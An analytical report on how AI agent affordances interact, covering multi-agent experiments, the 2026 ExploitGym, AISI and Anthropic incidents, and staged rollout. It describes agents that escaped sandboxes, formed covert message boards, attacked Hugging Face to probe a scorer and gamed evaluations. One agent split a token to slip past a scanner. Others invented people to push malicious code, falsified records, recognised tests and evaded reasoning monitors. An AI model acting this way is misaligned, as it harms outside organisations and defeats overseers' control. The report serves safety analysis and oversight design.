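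This is weak evidence of a harmful group effect. Private notes made up 44% of the hidden coordinator's actions and 11% of its workers'. This gap was the largest effect in the study, at 3.56 standard deviations, but Fukui found it only after the fact. The coordinator also had an obvious reason to write privately, because Fukui had told it that the others couldn't directly see its statements. The published averages imply that the coordinator accounts for about half the extra private notes compared with groups that had a visible leader.

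The workers' behaviour is better evidence. They didn't know about the coordinator, yet they made more private notes than agents in leaderless groups (11% of actions compared with 6%). But Fukui accepts that nobody has systematically checked whether the keyword counts measure what they should. The index also counts protective words as a sign of dissociation, while the study's title presents a loss of protective behaviour as a harm.

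Several results were null. Structure and instructions didn't interact on the main index (*p* = 0.56), although Fukui's summary table lists the hypothesis that they would as supported because structure had an effect by itself. They did interact on a secondary index that reversed the signs of the two word counts (*p* = 0.002). Fukui expected groups with visible leaders to show more dissociation than leaderless groups, but found no significant difference.

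All 125 groups that reviewed a faulty specification found at least one planted error, so the task was too easy to show whether structure affected their work. Fukui argues that the perfect score hid a distortion of the agents' internal states. But the signs of distortion came from a separate discussion task, so the experiment can't show that anything was wrong during the reviews.

Fukui registered the study after the discussions had finished and while the reviews were under way, but before analysing the data. In pilot tests, the share of runs in which Llama 3.3 found at least one error fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds of eight or nine runs each. Fukui attributes the drop to the group setting but reports no matching test of Llama working alone.

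### Pressure from users and fellow agents

Luo and colleagues measured harmful actions more directly in Workerville, the benchmark discussed earlier for its memory results. They cite the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as one reason to study how an agent's surroundings affect its behaviour. In the risky conditions, the user pressed the agent to act before getting approval, fellow agents presented shortcuts as normal, or the agent's memory contained resentment and examples of acting first. The fellow agents could send messages but had no tools, so the experiment measured their influence on one agent, not how a whole group would act.

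A separate AI judge looked for each of three harms: disclosing protected information, completing a high-impact action such as moving funds, and appearing to do a job while secretly doing it badly or leaving part of it out. The judges relied on what the agent did, not what it said it intended. For each harm, they agreed with human reviewers on 95% to 98% of 200 test records. Each model did each task only once under each combination of influences, so the results don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

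Luo and colleagues' results allow a direct test of whether the influences' effects are additive. The first column of figures starts from the 16.5% disclosure rate with no risky influence and adds the separate effect of each influence.

| Risky influences | Predicted disclosure | Actual disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| User and fellow agents | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| User and memory | 76.1% | 58.9% |
| Fellow agents and memory | 47.9% | 60.2% |
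| All three | 83.1% | 52.3% |

These are averages across the six models, so the last figure differs slightly from the pooled rate of 50.3% given earlier. Adding the separate effects would underestimate the danger from fellow agents and memory by about 12 percentage points and overestimate the danger from all three influences by about 31 points.

Luo and colleagues based the design on research into harmful behaviour by employees. As expected from that research, pressure from supervisors and bad examples from co-workers increased all three harms in every model. But the resemblance is limited, because much of the research on people concerns employees who retaliate against bad treatment, whereas these agents could do harm simply by obeying. The risky user, who played the supervisor, directly asked for things such as restricted material.

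The agents also behaved differently from people. Supportive colleagues can soften the effect of an abusive supervisor on employees, but cautious fellow agents only partly protected against a risky user. They reduced disclosure by 6.3 points and high-impact actions by 8.8 points, though not in every model, and did not significantly change the third harm. The reversal reported earlier, in which a cautious user and cautious fellow agents made an agent with a risky memory more harmful, appeared in all three harms. Luo and colleagues point out that current agents don't feel injustice or retaliate as people do, so explanations of human behaviour can't simply be applied to them.

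### When agents check one another

Fellow agents can also make an agent safer. In Workerville, disclosure fell from 16.5% to 2.4% when neutral fellow agents were replaced with ones that warned against unsafe requests and recommended checking first. Disclosure fell in all six models. Both versions included fellow agents, so the improvement came from what those agents wrote and not from having more of them.

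The same warnings were associated with more disclosure when the agent had a risky memory.

| | Neutral memory | Risky memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral fellow agents** | 16.5% | 40.9% |
| **Cautious fellow agents** | 2.4% | 59.6% |

The interaction is about 33 points. The published counts imply that at least a fifth of the disclosure results are missing when cautious fellow agents are combined with risky memory, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. Still, a company that tested its checking agents only alongside an assistant with a neutral memory could badly misjudge their value.

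A central checker can offset the risk from more attempts. Suppose the 100 independent agents send their work to a checker that catches 80% of failures. Each agent then has a 0.2% chance of an undetected failure, and the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 18%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this kind of model, which assumes that agents fail independently and that the checker catches a fixed share of errors. A checker that shares the agents' weaknesses would help less.

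*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines the error amplification factor as a group's error rate divided by a single agent's. A value below 1 means that the group removes more errors than it adds. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites factors from earlier research of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. The difference suggests that coordination helps, but the coordinated agents still had a higher error rate than a single agent.

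These figures are not multiples of the failure rate. A group cannot fail more than 100% of the time, so its failure rate could be 17.2 times a single agent's only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* defines a second amplification factor, which measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures.

Having agents discuss their answers is a less dependable check. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites research in which debate between agents didn't consistently beat a simple vote, and agents adopted another agent's wrong answer. Reid and colleagues say this conformity is more likely when no agent is assigned to criticise the others' claims. Assigning one agent to do so may help, as long as it doesn't just defer to the group.

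A checker must also act early enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their origins and found a median of five recorded steps between the first error and its visible effect. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and some agent then acted on it. Magentic-One, a system with a central coordinator, detected a problem in 41% of the runs examined because the coordinator flagged repetitive loops, but it didn't respond effectively. The company's checking agent would therefore need the power to hold a suspicious email, since a warning in a log wouldn't stop the assistant from sending it.

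## Incidents of 2026 and what combined in them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against outsiders on the real internet. In each case, the agents had several affordances and lacked some of the usual safeguards. The incidents could be explained by the combination of these conditions, by an ordinary security mistake, or by a model that was more capable or more persistent than earlier ones. Under each explanation, removing one condition would have had a different effect.

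### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. Each ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products.

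The agents could install software from a shared internal store, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed the others and began using the store as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined the records at OpenAI's invitation.

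OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents reached the internet through flaws in the shared store and found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed online. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Accounts of the motive differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use couldn't reveal the secret string. The agents soon worked out how to generate the string without solving the task, but they expected the scorer to read their records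 and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the records, so they could have passed by submitting the string.

In an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer among their reasons and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60%, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%. Other AI agents classified the reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully. If the results are roughly right, removing every answer from Hugging Face would have left the most common motive in place.

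### What removing one condition would have changed

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. The table adds two conditions, a route to the internet and the lack of an effective monitor.

| Condition | Evidence that it contributed | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
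| Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved | Fewer agents look for a way to cheat |
| Long runs | Agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to join the board | Fewer agents find the board or have time to use it |
| A channel between agents | Of 533 agents already on the board, over 90% joined the attack | A smaller or slower attack, though one agent could still misuse an exposed key |
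| A route to the internet | The agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face without one | No attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI's own systems stay at risk |
| No effective monitor | OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff over a day before the breach | Staff can stop the runs, if they act on the alert |

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, so each of these came up on the board about 47 times as often as a task that some model had solved. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If both figures are right, models had passed some impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.

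Only the route to the internet was clearly necessary for the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that can't reach a company can't break into it, so this is weak evidence about interaction, as the zeros in the Tencent experiment were. The other conditions affected how likely the attack was and how large it grew. Measuring how much each one mattered would require repeating the test with only that condition changed.

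OpenAI did something close to this by accident. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took control of the shared store and used it as a message board. A security alert on 27 June led staff to this activity, but they decided the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the store fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, then blocked the flaw and removed a shared password the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages in the new store by a different method. Fixing the known faults hadn't removed the channel, because agents could still write to a store that other agents could read.

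### An ordinary security failure?

Security teams will find much of this familiar. A shared service that many isolated programs can write to is a weakness whether or not the programs are AI agents, and so is a run that continues after it has compromised internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't grasp how significant the message board was in early July.

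This explanation accounts well for how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but less fully for the attack itself. Even the store's developer didn't know about some of the flaws, so OpenAI couldn't have repaired them in advance, although it could have kept agents away from the service or put a second barrier behind it. The store's poor protection also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents used it to organise an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task.

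### The model's part

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The 95% share alone doesn't show that the research model was more likely to join, because the share also depends on how many agents ran on each model. If OpenAI had launched 19 agents on the research model for each one on Sol, the two models would have joined at the same rate. Sol's participation also shows that a model OpenAI had judged fit for release could join the attack under these conditions, though in these tests it ran without its usual safeguards.

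Better evidence comes from the research model's training. OpenAI found that the model tried to probe systems outside its task more often as one of its training runs progressed, and that some of these attempts earned a reward. In some training tasks, OpenAI gave its models an official tool for working with other agents, and it believes this taught them to improvise channels when the tool was absent. The research model had also trained while agents were using an earlier message board.

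The model and the affordance are therefore hard to separate. The model has already learned to look for contact by the time a tester switches off the collaboration tool and labels the condition "no contact with other agents." A model never trained with the tool might behave differently in the same sandbox.

In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of a commercial product. This is evidence that the behavior depended on the harness and instructions as well as the model. But a hundredfold reduction doesn't make a large deployment safe. If about 100 of 10,000 agents would otherwise try to break out, about one would still be expected to try.

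### Whether the group achieved more than its members

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn how the scorer behaved after they submitted an answer. A lone agent would gain nothing from this, because its run ends when it submits. With a message board, the agents still running can use the result, so the benefit comes from the interaction between the channel and the large number of agents.

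The coordination's contribution to the breach is harder to judge. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues can't say how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. A matching run of isolated agents would have helped settle this.

The other agents were a poor safeguard. A search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But most agents that expressed ethical doubts carried on, and one gave as part of its justification that its peers were already taking part.

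### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models had to break into two simulated computer networks. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, again to measure full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

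In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI gives the number of runs, so readers can calculate a rate for the models involved. The counts below are derived from its statement that GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions, both in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17.

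| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 (0%) |

All the models had internet access and no classifiers, so neither condition can explain the difference between the models. A gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The comparison also assumes that every model faced the same difficulties, and some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

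Those faulty instructions are the clearest ordinary error in the case, but they can't fully explain it, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report also lists five possible factors, one of which is that nothing explicitly stated what the agents mustn't do online. Clearer rules might have helped, but OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified flaw, and many of them attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging that it was out of bounds.

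None of the 19 actions could have happened without internet access. AISI had allowed it so that agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It now says it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Because the affordance stayed the same while the model changed, a rule that required retesting only when agents received a new affordance wouldn't have caught the problem. AISI plans to restrict which parts of the internet agents can reach and to watch the tests as they run, which would let agents keep some of the access they need.

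### Affordances that nobody granted

AISI's agents had no official memory between runs and no official channel to other runs, but internet access gave them both. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed those instructions.

The same thing happened at OpenAI. Permission to install software gave agents a channel for messages, which also served as a memory store because the messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more time left. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

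This is a problem for cumulative testing as well as separate testing. A developer may think it is adding one affordance when it is adding three, and will then attribute their joint effect to the one it knows about. The capability hypergraph would show memory and contact as consequences of being able to write to a shared place only if the analyst had included that rule. A tester can look for some of these hidden affordances by having one run leave a harmless marker wherever it can write and checking whether a later run can read it.

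### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

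An ordinary error is the natural first explanation, since agents in a correctly configured closed test couldn't have reached those organisations. The involvement of three models also counts against blaming a single unusual one. But the wrong setting only made the breaches possible and didn't determine what the agents did. It would explain most of the harm if nearly all misconfigured runs ended in a breach. If most ended harmlessly, something else about the model or the task must have made the difference.

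### What incident reports leave out

AISI says internet access and missing classifiers have both been common in evaluations of the most advanced models. If nearly every cyber test uses these settings, they will be present in nearly every incident, even if they contribute little. These cases alone therefore can't establish that the pair is dangerous, because the incident rate depends on the total number of tests that used it. Ten incidents would be a rate of 50% if 20 tests used both settings, but only 0.5% if 2,000 did. AISI's 112 uneventful runs provide part of that total, though they can't show what the same models would have done with classifiers on.

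Reports cover only the incidents that somebody noticed. AISI investigated because data was leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, so an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and may find cases that raised no alarm at the time.

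The organisations were also reporting on themselves. OpenAI has an interest in calling the circumstances rare, and there is reason to doubt that description. Agents had been using the shared store to exchange messages since May, during ordinary training as well as cyber tests, and OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to improvise such message boards. Unsanctioned contact between agents therefore didn't depend on unusual conditions, even if the particular attack may have.

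Wijk and colleagues provide a partial check. They had over a thousand full records and six days at OpenAI, and they took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis. But OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about the text.

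There was so much material that they had to use AI to read much of it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The records weren't wholly reliable either, since agents had falsified a few entries in about 7% of them, apparently as small tests. The main counts are fairly secure because most of the messages survive, but the findings about motives are less certain.

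The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The claims about what a different harness or a working monitor would have changed therefore rest on OpenAI's own tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

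Even without new experiments, investigators could learn more by comparing harmful runs with similar harmless ones, as epidemiologists do in case-control studies. Suppose 6 of AISI's 10 harmful runs had faulty instructions, compared with 28 of the 112 others. The odds of harm would be 4.5 times as high with faulty instructions as without them. But if Mythos 5 received most of the faulty instructions, the difference could be due to the model instead, so investigators would need to repeat the comparison using only its 43 runs.

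## Staged rollout as evidence

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new agent affordance to a few users, watches what happens, and extends it to more people only if the results are good enough. The developer can count both the runs that went well and the runs that went wrong. Investigators of an incident start from the runs that went wrong, and often can't tell how many similar runs went well.

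### The case for learning in stages

People who favour this method can accept that affordances interact. They argue that only deployed combinations can do harm, so the others don't need testing. The email company's four affordances make 16 configurations, but it may only ever run four or five. It can test each of those as a whole, in the real harness and on real mail. It also doesn't need a list of the rules by which affordances combine, because a dangerous combination will show up as failures.

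Failures also do less damage when they first appear in a small pilot. Suppose a new combination fails in 1% of sessions. A pilot of 1,000 sessions would produce about 10 failures, which is enough to notice and few enough to repair by hand if the actions are reversible. An immediate release to everyone would produce about 10,000 failures in the first million sessions.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues from experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause. Critics of staged rollout have to propose an alternative, since no one can test a model until surprises are impossible.

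### Switches, stopping rules and rollback

A limited release restricts who gets an affordance or what they can do with it. Developers usually do this with a feature switch, a setting that turns a feature on or off for chosen accounts without a new version of the software. For example, 9to5Mac reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the switch was off for enterprise customers until their administrators turned it on. Switches also let developers fairly compare two similar groups in the same week, one with the feature and one without.

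A stopping rule specifies in advance which result will pause the rollout. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for training and evaluation. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had let a run continue after a security alert. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

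Stopping rules can also work inside a single session. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky, and approves or blocks each one so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), if the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

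Rollback, or returning to an earlier configuration, is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. OpenAI's guide for enterprises notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. Stopping a task may leave a working access token behind, and revoking a password doesn't halt work already under way. Memory also makes rollback harder. If the email company switches off overnight runs, the assistant keeps the notes it wrote overnight, and nobody has tested the old configuration with those notes.

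Here is how the company might introduce overnight runs.

| Stage | Who gets them | What the assistant may do overnight | What pauses the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 staff | Label mail and write drafts | A draft containing another client's material |
| 2 | 20 staff | Also send mail to colleagues, after an automated check | A confidential message to the wrong colleague |
| 3 | Everyone | Also send mail to clients, after the same check | Any message to the wrong client |

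### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the company needs about 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1% limit.

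In stage 2, each of the 20 staff has one overnight run per weeknight, for a total of 100 runs a week. The company would need 30 clean weeks to reach 3,000 runs. If it moves on after four weeks, it has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 0.75%.

Even this limit on the failure rate assumes that someone would notice every failure. If the company's checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles. Restarting the count after a failed trial can also mislead. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the company makes a small fix after each failed trial, but none of the fixes helps. Each new trial of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of being clean by luck, and the chance of at least one clean trial in five is about 23%.

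Repeated runs of the same test are rarely independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios on Claude Code in auto mode, 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. If the runs were independent, that would support a success rate below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are weak evidence about an untried scenario, so the safer upper bound there is 3/72, or about 4%. The attackers had also tuned their messages against an older model, so neither figure covers an attacker who adapts to the new ones.

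Combinations require far more data than single features. If two features each occur independently in 10% of sessions, both occur in 1%, so collecting 3,000 sessions with both takes about 300,000 sessions. If a third independent feature also occurs in 10%, collecting 3,000 sessions with all three takes about three million.

A rare combination causes failures in only a small proportion of sessions, but in a large service that can still be many failures. If joint sessions make up 1% of the total and fail 5% of the time, one session in 2,000 fails overall. A pilot of 3,000 ordinary sessions would then have a 22% chance of showing no failures, while a service with a million sessions a week would have about 500 a week.

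A better reply is to switch both features on for a test group, in which case 3,000 sessions may be enough. This works well for a pair that somebody has thought to test. It is less useful if the features are rarely used together, or if the test group uses them more cautiously than people who would have chosen them.

### What a limited release revealed at OpenAI

OpenAI's account of long-horizon models describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, which soon revealed behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

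In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, got out and posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same kind of barrier, so the sandbox had seemed adequate. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the token in two and had its program reassemble the pieces later, so that the scanner never processed the whole token.

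OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. Because each step may look acceptable alone, it also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Then it reran some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

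This supports the optimists on the main point, because limited use exposed failures that tests had missed, and OpenAI was able to stop. The evidence for the repair is weaker. OpenAI doesn't give the number of users, sessions or failures, so nobody else can calculate a limit from the evidence. The reruns used the situations that had inspired the safeguards, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

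A rollout also provides evidence only about the runs it includes. At the time of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and its main training runs, and didn't monitor every evaluation in which a model could use tools. The attack came from an evaluation, and OpenAI learned of it a week late, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Restricting Astra's cyber functions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the "critical" level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding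 each step.

OpenAI then staged the release by user and by function. Organisations in its Daybreak security programme got the model first, and paying subscribers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions, and more defenders were to get access later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

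Most of the published evidence comes from pre-release tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, an existing benchmark. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

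Another test imitated the conditions of the July breach. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of tests, so we can't tell how high Astra's failure rate could still be. With no failures in 30 tests, a rate of up to about 10% would be plausible, but with none in 3,000, the limit would be about 0.1%.

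The restricted stage has since shown that the tools are useful to defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. Misuse is much harder to learn about this way, because vetted defenders don't behave like attackers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) also reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models without safeguards.

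OpenAI also withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### When users extend the agent's autonomy

A developer can plan each stage carefully and still lose control of the pace, because users change how they work with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

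The median stretch of uninterrupted work stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest stretches, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that much of it came from users and from changes to the product. A company that retested only when it changed the model or granted a permission would have missed this growth.

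Anthropic replies that experienced users supervise differently, and not necessarily less. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That fits active monitoring, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks that need more correction. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic's later research found a problem with the cautious first stage. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action, and they approved 97% of requests. To learn whether users were really checking, researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped one request for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers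 weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people may do better in real work. Still, a long approval stage with no accidents is poor evidence that users were preventing accidents.

Anthropic then extended auto mode in steps. Its staff had already been using it by default, and from 14 August it became the default for individual and team subscribers. Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Among real sessions that a safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These figures don't measure the rate across all sessions, and they don't prove that auto mode caused the difference, since people who choose it may do different work.

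### Effects that arrive late

Some failures appear only after a rollout stage has ended. For example, a note planted in an agent's memory can stay there for weeks before it does harm. To catch these failures, the company can lengthen each stage, keep a comparison group on the old configuration, and retest the agent with the notes that have built up in its memory.

That works if the company knows roughly how long to wait. Rapid growth makes the problem worse because new users dominate the averages. If the number of users doubles every month and nobody leaves, then at any time half of them have had the feature for less than a month. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so an average taken then would mostly have reflected new users. The company can avoid this by reporting failures separately for each month of use, but it will have the least data on the agents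 with the longest histories.

### Harm that a rollback can't undo

Starting with reversible actions limits the damage while the company learns. It also seems to leave plenty to learn from, since only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from customers' agents appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is what the email company wants its assistant to do.

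Months of clean drafts don't show how the assistant will behave once it can send them. Limiting a release also doesn't always limit the harm. When OpenAI's long-horizon model posted its result on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted while another company was evaluating the model. The leak was harmless and even helped the contest, but a client's contract could have spread the same way.

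For harm that the company can't accept even once, it needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the agent behaving well, because counting clean runs can't rule out a rare failure. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 300 failures in 300,000 messages. OpenAI's enterprise guide suggests identifying the most serious thing an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision, and placing limits there. Anthropic takes this approach with some actions in auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outsider, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

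### Agents that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, clean results before release are misleading. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report, in its safety document for those models, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra's clean record in the test with tempting targets could therefore mean that it respects limits or that it recognised the test.

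Staged rollout has an advantage over laboratory tests because the work is real and the agent has less reason to suspect a test. OpenAI also tries to bring real work into its tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulations of staff using the company's coding agent.

But a pilot differs from a full release in ways an agent might detect, such as heavier monitoring, fewer permissions or a familiar group of users. A model that behaved well only under those conditions would pass every stage until the developer relaxed them. Better monitoring would help, but the safety document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. None of these sources shows a model waiting for a wider release before misbehaving, but a pilot without misbehavior would not rule that out.

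### Customers who assemble their own configurations

The optimists' argument depends on the developer knowing which configurations people deploy. Users create many configurations themselves, even in Anthropic's own product. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode partly addresses this by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on.

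Anthropic has much less control when customers build their own agents on its models. It sees individual requests but can't reliably link them into sessions, so it could see an agent read a private file and later see a message go out without knowing both came from the same session. It also can't see whether a person reviews the agent's work afterwards.

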